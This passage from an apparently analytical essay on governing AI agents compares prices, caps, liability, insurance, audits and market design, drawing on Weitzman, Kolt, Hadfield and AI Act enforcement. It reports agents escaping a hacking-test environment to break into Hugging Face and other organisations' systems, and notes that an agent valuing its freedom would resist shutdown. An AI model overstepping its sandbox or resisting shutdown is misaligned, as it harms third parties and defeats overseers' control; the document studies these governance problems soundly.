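- If *B″* = −6, the loss is 3, so Δ = 4 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −2 and a cap is better.

A large negative *B″* means that missing the target even slightly does a lot of damage. Weitzman's examples include a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but it might not attract enough of them, and a shortage would be disastrous.

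In the earlier database example, by contrast, each request cost other users 4 cents however many requests there were, so *B″* was zero and a price was better. A cap is better when harm rises steeply past a threshold. Suppose the database can handle 1,000 requests a minute and crashes if it receives more. The operator sets a charge that it expects to bring in 900 requests, but the agents value the service more than it guessed and send 1,100, so the database fails for everyone. A cap of 1,000 would have turned away some useful requests but kept the service running. Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves and small errors, so it can't give an exact value for a sudden collapse, but the conclusion is the same.

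Caps also do better when marginal cost is nearly flat, as it may often be for software that can repeat an action endlessly. Suppose every unwanted message is worth half a cent to its sender, whether it is the first or the millionth. A charge of 0.4 cents stops none of them and a charge of 0.6 cents stops them all, so no charge reliably produces a moderate number. In the first case above, reducing *C″* from 2 to 0.5 changes the advantage of a price from 0.5 to −4.

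Having many firms strengthens the case for a price over a cap. A single price leads the firms with the lowest costs to do most of the work, and high costs at one firm partly offset low costs at another. In the second case above, where a cap was better by 2, splitting the same activity among four firms with unrelated costs would make a price better by 0.25. But if their costs rise and fall together, the four firms act like one and the cap is still better by 2. Weitzman expected costs to move together among firms that use similar technology, as deployers do when their agents run on the same model.

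Weitzman also rejected the common claim that prices let a regulator manage with less information, because the regulator needs the same facts to choose the right price as the right quantity. He observed that companies rarely let their own divisions trade at internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and gave up. Some harms are also too hard to measure to charge for. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but easy to check which anti-pollution technology the mine uses. Similarly, an inspector may not be able to tell how much private information an agent has leaked, but can easily see whether it has access to customer records.

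His comparison matters only because the regulator can't correct its mistakes at once. If it could revise a price continually and firms responded immediately, the choice between prices and quantities would need another basis. The operator of an agent market could come close to continual revision by changing its charge every few minutes, as the electricity trial did. That weakens the case for caps where a few minutes at the wrong charge do little harm, but not where they are enough to cause a disaster.

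The regulator can use both methods. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, noted that a price with upper and lower limits on quantity works better than either method alone, because the regulator can tune the combination to suit the case. For example, the database operator could charge 4 cents per request and refuse any requests after the first thousand in a minute.

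### When the usual remedies fail

Both Shavell and Weitzman assumed that the party they wanted to influence responds to costs. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that this holds for AI agents. A principal who hires a person can set incentives beforehand, monitor the work, and afterwards enforce the agreement through dismissal, legal penalties or damage to the person's reputation. Kolt argues that each of these remedies may fail when the agent is a machine.

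A company can pay a manager partly in shares, so that the manager gains when the owners do, but an AI agent has no use for shares. A developer might try to build in a desire for money, but an agent that managed your savings would then have a financial interest of its own, which is a conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The threat of a shutdown might deter an agent that valued its freedom, but such an agent would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

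Monitoring is difficult because agents may act faster than people can follow, and because some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even with a full record. Kolt cites three legal scholars who see a contradiction in asking humans to supervise systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same weaknesses, and a failure would do more damage once people relied on them. Even if monitoring were perfect, somebody would still have to stop the problems it identified.

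These objections matter less when the penalty falls on the firm behind the agent. Kolt acknowledges research suggesting that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations. A penalty on the firm can work if the firm can foresee and control what its agent does. If it can't, limiting what the agent can reach is safer than punishing the firm later. Kolt wants agents to serve interests beyond their users', more visibility into what agents do, and new liability rules, but he doesn't recommend limits in place of liability.

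Hadfield and Koh ask whether some agents should need a licence to trade. A government might set minimum standards for how developers train and test agents. It might also require specialised training for agents that work in law or finance or manage critical infrastructure, much as it requires qualifications from human professionals. Agents might have to stay on approved platforms where others can monitor them, and some might be too dangerous to admit to any market. Hadfield and Koh offer these as questions for economists to study, and leave open whether public or private bodies should issue the licences and how the standards should change as agents become more capable.

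The comparison with human professions is imperfect because a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, whereas a lawyer who has passed the exam remains the same person. A licence would either have to lapse with each new version, which would be expensive, or cover versions that no examiner had tested.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has rules of this kind in its AI Act. It adopted the Act in June 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models, which developers supply for many different uses, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Commission's AI Office was very cooperative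 during the first year. But by August 2026, he writes, the office expected providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have either signed a code of practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also monitor them once they are on the market, report serious incidents, and have outside experts test them. These duties apply whether or not a model has ever harmed anyone. If a provider fails to comply, the Commission can evaluate its model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

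For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the Commission has a one-in-five chance of discovering a breach and imposing the full fine, the firm's expected loss is €120 million. By the deterrence condition, the fine then deters only breaches that earn the firm less than that. The power to keep a model off the European market could be a much stronger deterrent.

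The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire or who gets credit. The law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. By then it had a serious case to examine. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an OpenAI agent taking a test of hacking skills in July found a previously unknown flaw in its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

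In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and raised the question of whether the Act covered the incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts concluded that it didn't apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing but that they would take effect if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The companies may contest that reading in court.

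On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in an interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Office still didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is the monitoring problem that Kolt describes, and a duty to report can't solve it because companies can't report information they don't have.

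Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had so far found no breach and imposed no penalty. In November Virkkunen still described requests for information as the first step and said formal investigations could follow. The Act had let an authority demand answers within weeks of gaining its powers, but there was no evidence yet that it had changed how any agent behaved.

### Rules that age

Supporters of markets could cite much of this history. Legislators, like the people who train a model, can't foresee every situation. An exemption for testing makes sense if tests harm nobody outside the laboratory, but these tests did cause harm outside it. The dispute over what the exemption means reflects a specification gap in the law itself. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for general-purpose models until more than two years after the Act was adopted, and developers released several generations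 of models in that time.

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to apply the rules they have. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Even a much larger team would lack the knowledge that, as Hayek argued, only people on the spot have. Weitzman accepted this part of the argument, writing that circumstances would change before a regulator could finish drawing up instructions for every one of them.

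Some rules go out of date much more slowly than others. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size may soon catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. A rule against entering other people's computer systems without permission doesn't need updating when the next model appears, because it concerns what an agent does and not how the agent works. Enforcing it also takes less knowledge, since the regulator doesn't have to work out how much intrusion would be best. But a general rule leaves more to interpretation, so firms may not know exactly what it allows until a court or regulator has decided some cases.

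Rules can also take effect quickly. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, about four months later. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, that same day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can go directly to court. Some other rules, such as automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, work even faster.

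The ban has most of the features that favour a rule over a price. The victims are outside the transaction, the people who run such apps may be hard to find or unable to pay, and no amount of the activity is acceptable, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate the right level. Even so, when the ban took effect, the Commission was still consulting on its draft guidelines and was due to continue until 8 January 2027.

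## The case for public goals enforced by liability, insurance and private auditors

Legislators can often agree on a goal before anyone has worked out the best way to achieve it, as they did with the European ban on intimate-image apps. Supporters of a third position would therefore have a public authority decide how much harm is acceptable, and let private parties who stand to lose money work out how to stay within that limit. For example, insurers would charge careless firms more, and licensed auditors would design and run tests of agents.

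### Firms that cannot pay

Liability fails when the injurer can't pay, as Shavell observed. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs an agent that could cause a $100 million loss, say by corrupting the records of a chain of hospitals. The chance of this is 3% a year, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would reduce it to 1%.

The precaution lowers the expected loss from $3 million to $1 million a year, so society saves $2 million by spending $1 million. But the firm can't lose more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss falls only from $300,000 to $100,000, and it won't spend $1 million to save $200,000. Threatening to double the damages wouldn't change the firm's decision, because it couldn't pay even the original sum.

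More generally, let *A* be the firm's assets, *L* the loss and *c* the yearly cost of a precaution that cuts the risk from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The firm takes the precaution only if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*A*, *L*) > *c*.

In the example, taking care is worthwhile for the firm only if 0.02 × *A* exceeds $1 million, so the firm needs more than $50 million in assets. A large developer would have that much and a start-up probably wouldn't, even if both ran the same agent.

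Now suppose the law requires anyone who runs such an agent to carry $100 million of insurance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $3 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. The firm can save $2 million by spending $1 million, so it takes the precaution. Its lack of assets no longer matters, because the insurer would have to pay for the harm and bases the premium on that risk.

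Compulsory cover also affects whether the firm runs the agent at all. Without insurance, the agent costs the firm $300,000 a year in expected losses, so the firm profits if the agent earns more than that. With insurance, the agent has to earn $2 million to pay for the premium and the precaution. An agent that earns $1 million a year isn't worth its risk to the public, and compulsory cover makes it unprofitable to run, so no official has to judge its value.

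Whether the firm takes the precaution depends on how much cover the law requires. If the law required only $20 million, the precaution would reduce the premium by $400,000 and the expected loss of the firm's own money by $200,000, a total still less than the precaution's cost. The firm would take the precaution only if the required cover exceeded $40 million. A legislature that sets a low minimum to spare small firms may make them pay premiums without making them more careful.

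### What an insurer has to know

The example assumes that the insurer can see whether the firm took the precaution. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way and the precaution saves the firm nothing. This is worse than having no insurance, since an uninsured firm would gain $200,000 from taking the precaution. Making the firm pay the first $5 million of any loss would restore only half of that incentive. The insurer does better to inspect the firm, or to refuse cover unless the firm takes the precaution. The insurance contract then works much like a rule set in advance, except that the insurer loses money if the rule is bad.

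The insurer also has to know that the precaution reduces the risk from 3% to 1%, and it learns this slowly if losses are rare. Among 100 firms that took no precaution, about three would have a loss in a typical year, but there is roughly a one-in-five chance of one loss or none, which is what the insurer would expect from careful firms. By the time it had enough years of claims, developers would have replaced the models several times. Insurers of agents therefore need ways to test an agent before it does any harm.

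Even an insurer that charges accurate premiums can go bankrupt if many losses happen at once. Suppose it covers 100 firms like the one in the example, all of which have taken the precaution, so it expects one $100 million loss a year. If the losses are independent, reserves of $500 million will be sufficient in more than 999 years out of 1,000. But if all 100 agents run on the same model, a flaw in it could make them all fail together. If that happens about once a century, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes as $10 billion in a single year, and the insurer's reserves cover only 5% of that.

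Like the firm it was supposed to discipline, an insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has little reason to charge for a disaster that would exceed its reserves. It could limit how many of its clients use one model, or charge more to cover a popular one so that premiums reflect a danger no single customer sees. A government could also promise to pay whatever insurers can't, but unless it charged for that promise according to risk, firms would again have little reason to prevent the worst cases.

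### Existing law, and agents with assets of their own

A firm has no reason to insure against harm unless it could be liable for it. Agency law already settles who is liable in many cases. Riedl and Desai describe its rules on couriers and spending limits. It also holds principals to contracts their agents were authorised to make, and often to contracts the other side had good reason to think were authorised. If courts apply the same rules to software, a shop can't refuse a delivery just because its agent ordered too much stock. The law also forbids a person buying on someone else's behalf to take secret payments from the seller. If a court placed the same duty on the company supplying a shopping agent, the shopper who paid $450 instead of $425 would have a claim against that company.

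Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls it "glib" to say that the user is responsible, because people who deal with an agent may be unable to find out who its user is. She notes that agents available in mid-2025, such as Operator, needed the user to enter a name and card details for every purchase, but that developers intend to remove such steps. She and Koh found that there was no registration system for agents, so she proposes a public register that would link each agent to somebody who can answer a lawsuit. Private registers could do some of this, but they bind only their own members.

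Under this proposal, businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, or face penalties. Everyone who trades with agents would then help enforce the rules. The authority could also punish an agent quickly by cancelling its registration, because the agent could then no longer earn anything.

Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need the legal personhood that she and Koh considered. Companies acquired it partly because tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind it was expensive. An agent with legal personhood could pay claims from insurance instead of its own assets. A reserve of assets would resemble the deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose, but it would cover everything the agent does instead of a single task.

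A capital requirement could make matters worse if it also limited the owner's liability. A firm with $500 million in assets would have bought the precaution in the earlier example because it could lose the full $100 million. If it could put $1 million into the agent and shield its other assets from victims' claims, the precaution would save it only $20,000 a year. To prevent this, the law would have to leave the owner liable for the rest or require the agent to hold close to $100 million. Tying up that much money at 5% interest costs $5 million a year, so insurance at about $1 million would be much cheaper if insurers were willing to sell it.

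### Regulatory markets

Insurers and courts both need someone who can judge whether an agent is safe. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed creating an industry for this purpose in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In the version that Hadfield describes in 2026, the scheme has five steps:

1. The government chooses the outcomes it wants, as numbers where possible. Self-driving cars might have to have fewer accidents than human drivers. A language model might have to make it no easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
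2. The government licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires developers to hire one of these regulators. The regulator turns the outcomes into technical requirements and tests, which the developer has to satisfy.
4. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. A developer that hires no regulator, or doesn't meet its regulator's requirements, faces penalties.
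5. The government keeps checking results. If a regulator's methods fall short, it can suspend or withdraw the licence, and the developers move to another regulator.

The private regulators compete on cost and on how little they burden their customers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, explains that they do not compete on how well they achieve the public goals, because they must all achieve them to keep their licences. Suppose the government decides that shopping agents may make no more than one unauthorised purchase in 100,000. One regulator might have people review a sample of transactions, while another builds a simulated shop and runs a million purchases overnight. If both methods work, the cheaper one wins customers, and government officials do not need the technical knowledge to build the simulation themselves.

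Hadfield proposes regulatory markets to address two problems. Governments can't write detailed technical requirements, because there is no established science of testing AI models and most of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies that build them. Governments have therefore left many of the details to industry, as the EU did when its AI Act relied on private standards bodies. This lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear, which Hadfield calls a "democratic deficit". A regulatory market would return that decision to the government, and firms that can raise private capital would do the research.

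The closest existing arrangement is probably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. FINRA has shown that a private body can discipline an industry under public supervision. But it has a monopoly, so it provides no evidence about competition between regulators, and the Commission supervises its rules and procedures without setting outcomes. Hadfield also cites critics who think FINRA has come to resemble a government agency.

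Hadfield admits that the scheme depends on the government's ability to regulate the regulators. She expects this to be easier than regulating developers directly, because there would be fewer firms to watch and officials can judge results without knowing how to produce them. That seems right for car accidents or unauthorised purchases, which happen often enough to measure. But a government can't rely on counting biological attacks after they happen. It would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which would require the science that Hadfield says is missing.

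### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In a regulatory market, developers choose and pay the private regulators that judge them. Similarly, firms that issued securities paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, follow Clark and Hadfield in making this comparison, and warn that private regulators could fail to notice new risks in the same way. They also expect AI companies to pay more to a regulator they think will evaluate them favourably.

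Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, and she regards this as the source of the scheme's main benefit, cheaper and less burdensome regulation. But a regulator that goes too far in pleasing them loses its licence and therefore all its customers, and its competitors have a reason to report it. Private regulators can also use their revenue to pay for expertise that a public agency may not be able to afford. She doesn't claim that this prevents capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. But public officials also face lobbying and hope for jobs in industry, and she thinks capture is probably no more likely with private regulators and may well be less likely.

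Her argument works better when one auditor is lax than when they all are. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from each of 20 clients, and one of them threatens to leave unless the auditor passes a defective agent. Giving in would save $1 million a year, but losing the licence would cost $20 million a year. By the deterrence condition, the auditor should refuse if the chance of discovery is more than 5%. But if every other auditor is lenient, a strict one may lose all 20 clients anyway. The threat of losing the licence then adds almost no deterrence, and the government can hardly withdraw every licence at once. The leading rating agencies failed in this second way, making similar mistakes at the same time.

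### Payments that keep regulators vigilant

If customers reward leniency, the government could pay private regulators to be strict. Bova and colleagues used a mathematical model to find out which kind of payment would work. In the model, each regulator chooses to be careful or lax. AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely or skip precautions to reach the market sooner, at the risk of a disaster. In the main example, being careful costs a regulator 1 unit more than being lax. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax regulator never does. The government has 1.2 units to spend for each company.

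It can spend them in two ways. A *bounty* pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays the regulator in any case, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Their formulas give the following average profits for the regulator:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
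|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A careful regulator earns more than a lax one only under the vigilant incentive, and only when companies adjust their conduct to the regulator they face, which Bova and colleagues expect them to learn to do. A careful regulator then deters unsafe conduct, so it catches nobody and never collects a bounty. A larger bounty wouldn't help. With a bounty of 2 units, a careful regulator could profit from companies that were always unsafe, but they would soon learn to behave safely while it was watching, and the profit would disappear.

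Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment because its companies are safe, while the lax one loses it. Let *k* be the extra cost of being careful and *q* the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. When companies adjust in this way, care is worthwhile if the payment *g* satisfies

*g* > *k* / (1 − *q*²).

The *q* is squared because companies compete in pairs, and a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If a lax regulator caught half of the unsafe companies (*q* = 0.5), the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

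Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whichever of their peers were doing best. Under bounties, the regulators eventually stopped investing in care, and the companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators stayed careful when companies gain from rushing but society would prefer that they didn't. Others became complacent because, as the table's first row shows, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 once companies act safely under either kind of regulator. Some companies then went back to taking risks.

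Reputation can also act as an unstated bounty for finding dangerous agents. If auditors win contracts by exposing such agents, the auditors that are best at deterring danger will have the fewest findings to show potential clients.

In the model, a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate deterred all the unsafe conduct that society wanted to prevent, so it did better on safety than the market. But it also slowed companies down where the risk was small and speed was valuable, whereas private regulators stopped investing in care there. On balance, Bova and colleagues prefer the market when nobody knows how large the risks are. They also found that excessive regulation matters little when failures do enough harm to outsiders, so their case for a market over direct regulation looks weakest for the most dangerous agents.

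These results depend on companies being able to tell careful regulators from lax ones, and on the government finding out what the lax ones missed. The government may be able to wait until an agent has caused harm and then ask who approved the agent, which is easier than finding the flaw beforehand. It still needs its own staff to monitor AI companies, and Bova and colleagues describe regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation.

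### Voluntary audits in California

No government has yet set up a regulatory market for AI, but two American states have passed laws that use parts of the idea. California enacted two such laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and how they can lose their status.

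An approved organisation may assess an AI system's risks using the measures and methods it proposed in its application. It may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must remain free from the company's control, and it must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding. Companies don't have to hire such an organisation, because the law explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system.

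Earlier drafts of the law, traced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered companies a strong reason to volunteer. At first, a developer sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its system. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. The enacted law includes neither provision. Under it, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The legislature also dropped a proposed commission that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have set a minimum standard and an advanced one.

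Under the original defence, a developer could have paid for a certificate that blocked its victims' claims. Developers would have had a strong reason to choose lenient auditors, and lax audits would have harmed people who had no say in that choice. Without the defence, companies have much less reason to use the system. A good audit may help a wealthy developer in court, but it does little for a firm with $10 million in assets and a possible loss of $100 million. SB 813 also sets no outcomes for auditors to achieve, so the agency can judge their competence and independence but cannot measure their results against a public target.

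The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work or take clients in which they have a financial interest, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as a conflict. They also can't assign someone to audit a company for which that person did related work in the previous 12 months. Anyone may report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

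The rules are looser for auditors who move to jobs with clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The enacted text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish. The auditor must give its report to the client and keep it for ten years, but the law doesn't require it to send a copy to the state, so officials may not learn that an auditor missed something until somebody complains.

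### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These developers can't avoid scrutiny by not volunteering, as they can under SB 813.

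The law covers a narrower range of harms than a general scheme for agents would. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the law makes large developers disclose how they plan to reduce the "catastrophic risks" of their most advanced models, and auditors assess whether they comply. An auditor can find that a developer broke its promises, but the government hasn't said how much risk those promises should allow. That leaves developers with much of the discretion that Hadfield wanted governments to take back.

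The penalties are small for companies of this size. Before Pritzker signed the bill, My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that it set penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, and private citizens gained no new right to sue. Even if every violation were sure to be discovered, a $3 million fine would deter only those worth less than that to the developer, which might gain more by releasing a model a few days early. The developer could still lose customers or insurance coverage if the findings of a bad audit became known.

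Most of the law applies from 1 January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028, a year before California requires auditors to register.

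## Can prices and payoffs supply the objective that training left out?

Before a legislature can write a goal into law or an auditor can test an agent against it, somebody has to say what the goal is. The larger claim for markets is that they can close the specification gap without anyone stating the goal. To do that, payments would have to both carry information about what people want and give an agent, or the firm behind it, a reason to act accordingly. A payment can easily do one without the other.

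### Payoffs as rewards

An agent that keeps learning while it trades will do more of whatever earns it money, so the market's payoff rule serves as its reward. *The Market Is the Reward* points out that researchers who train a trading agent usually treat the market as fixed and credit the agent with its profits, even though the same agent might have learned to behave quite differently under a different payoff rule.

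Suppose a booking site lets its agent learn from what the agent earns on two flights from Melbourne to Washington, one for $1,100 with a 29-hour wait and one for $1,160 with a two-hour wait. If the site pays a 5% commission, the agent earns $58 on the more expensive ticket and $55 on the cheaper one, so it learns to sell expensive tickets. That happens to suit this traveller, but the agent would learn just as readily to sell a $1,900 ticket that was no better. If the site pays the agent for saving the traveller money, the agent learns to book the flight with the 29-hour wait. Paying the agent only when the traveller books again would come closer to rewarding what she wants, since the wait affects whether she returns. But that payment may come months later, and it also depends on the weather, the airline and rival sites' prices.

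Each of these payoff rules leaves a gap of its own, so someone has to choose among them. *The Market Is the Reward* treats the choice as a problem with two levels:

maximise *J*(*θ*, *π*\*(*θ*)) over the permitted rules *θ*, provided that *U*ₕ(*θ*, *π*\*(*θ*)) is at least *u*ₕ for every person *h*.

Here *θ* stands for the market's rules, *π*\*(*θ*) for how people and agents behave once they have adapted to those rules, and *J* for the designer's declared goal. *U*ₕ is how well person *h* does, and *u*ₕ is a minimum for that person, such as what they get in the existing market.

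The charge for database requests is a simple case. The operator chooses the charge, the agent sends requests until another one isn't worth paying for, and *J* is the value of the requests minus the delay they cause other users. With no charge, the agent sends 100 requests and *J* is 95 cents. A charge of 2 cents raises *J* to 156 cents and a charge of 4 cents raises it to 177, but at 6 cents it falls to 158. To find the best charge, the operator has to work out how the agent will respond to each one.

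The condition on *U*ₕ is harder to meet than it looks. Even if the operator refunded all the money it collected, the 4-cent charge would leave the agent's principal 78 cents worse off, because the agent would send fewer requests. To cover that loss, the other users, who save 160 cents, would have to give the principal some of their gain.

The designer also has to supply *J*, and the paper warns that agents can game a badly chosen market goal like any other reward. Designing the market therefore moves the specification problem from the agent's reward to *J*. This can still be an improvement, because outsiders can read and dispute a published goal more easily than a model's weights. But the traveller's dislike of long waits counts only if somebody includes it in *J*. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks who gets a say in the rules that emerge when agents make deals. Baronchelli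 expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. In that case each platform would choose its own *J*, and people affected by deals between platforms might have nobody to complain to.

### A simulated market

*The Market Is the Reward* tests the two-level problem in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A sponsor with a budget of 400 units supports up to 60 contracts, each on whether a particular dataset will be released by day 12. A monitor searches for evidence, a market maker stands ready to buy and sell, a reviewer settles each contract, and an exchange matches the orders. Ten principals have strong agents, ten have weak ones, and ten slow traders act for themselves in only 30% of the steps.

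In this market, *J* is the total reduction in error from the starting estimates to the final prices, minus 0.5 for every contract that the reviewer settles wrongly. The error of an estimate is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the dataset comes out and 0 if it doesn't. If the starting estimate is 50%, the final price implies 80%, and the dataset comes out, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, which adds 0.21 to *J*.

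The researchers compared two designs. In the separate design, each function pursued its own goal. The monitor maximised its reports, the market maker minimised its losses, the reviewer prepared for a complete lack of evidence, and the exchange maximised trading volume. In the joint design, the researchers searched for the combination of settings with the highest *J*, provided that slow traders didn't lose more than 2 units on average. They then tested both designs in 40 simulated worlds not used for tuning. The joint design raised the average *J* by 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69, and did better in 37 of the 40 worlds.

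Nearly all of this gain came from changing the trading rule. Under continuous trading, agents acted before the slow traders in every step. Batch clearing collected all the orders in a step and executed them at a single price. Switching to batch clearing raised *J* from 2.53 to 4.69 and turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2. When only agents took part, the two rules gave the same result.

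The monitor's pay had a different effect. If the sponsor paid for every report, the monitor also posted repeats of old news, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. The paper says that this follows largely from how the researchers built the simulation. They set the chance of a wrong settlement at

*a* × exp(−(*r*/*ρ* + *γE*)),

where *a* is how ambiguous the contract is, *r* is the reviewer's effort, *ρ* sets how much effort is needed, *E* is the amount of independent evidence, and *γ* is how useful that evidence is for settling the contract. Repeats use up the reviewer's effort and add nothing to *E*. For example, with *a* = 0.2 and no useful evidence, a reviewer whose *r*/*ρ* is 2 makes a mistake 2.7% of the time. If repeats take up half of that effort, the figure rises to 7.4%.

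Paying for new evidence alone prevented almost two-thirds of the wrong settlements but raised *J* only from 2.62 to 2.71, so a designer who tracked only *J* would hardly have noticed the problem.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before running the simulation, and the effect they expected to drive the gain didn't appear. They expected evidence to replace review, so that tuning the monitor and the reviewer together would help more as evidence became more useful. Instead, the gain from tuning them together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as *γ* rose from 0 to 1. A reviewer prepared for the worst case still benefits from evidence when it arrives, so the monitor and the reviewer needed less coordination than the researchers had assumed.

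Most of these runs used formulas in place of participants. In six more worlds, two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, read invented news items and estimated each contract's chances. Batch clearing again raised *J* in all six, by about 1.1, but it no longer protected the slow traders, who earned slightly less under it.

The researchers collected the models' estimates once and replayed them under every design, so neither model learned from a payoff. The simulation therefore can't show whether payoffs teach a language model what its principal wants, but it gives some reason to think that market rules interact and that the best rule depends on who is trading. The researchers chose every parameter themselves, and they treat the results as a guide to the direction of each effect but not its size in a real market.

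### Proving what a market's rules allow

A simulation samples only some of the ways a market could run. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) instead proposes writing a market's core rules in a mathematical language and proving what they permit. These rules determine which orders may be matched, which take priority, and what happens to unmatched orders. The paper models buy and sell orders as chemicals in a solution. Compatible orders react to produce a trade, a better-priced order blocks a worse one from reacting, and unmatched orders stay for the next step.

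Their main example is about speed. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $100, and news then makes it worth $101. On most exchanges, which process orders as they arrive, a fast trader can buy the share before the dealer withdraws the offer. An agent that learned from its profits there would learn to be fast, even if being a millisecond faster helped nobody else. If the exchange collected orders for a second and executed them together, the dealer would have time to withdraw. If she didn't, several traders would have to bid against one another for the share, and she would get most of the $1.

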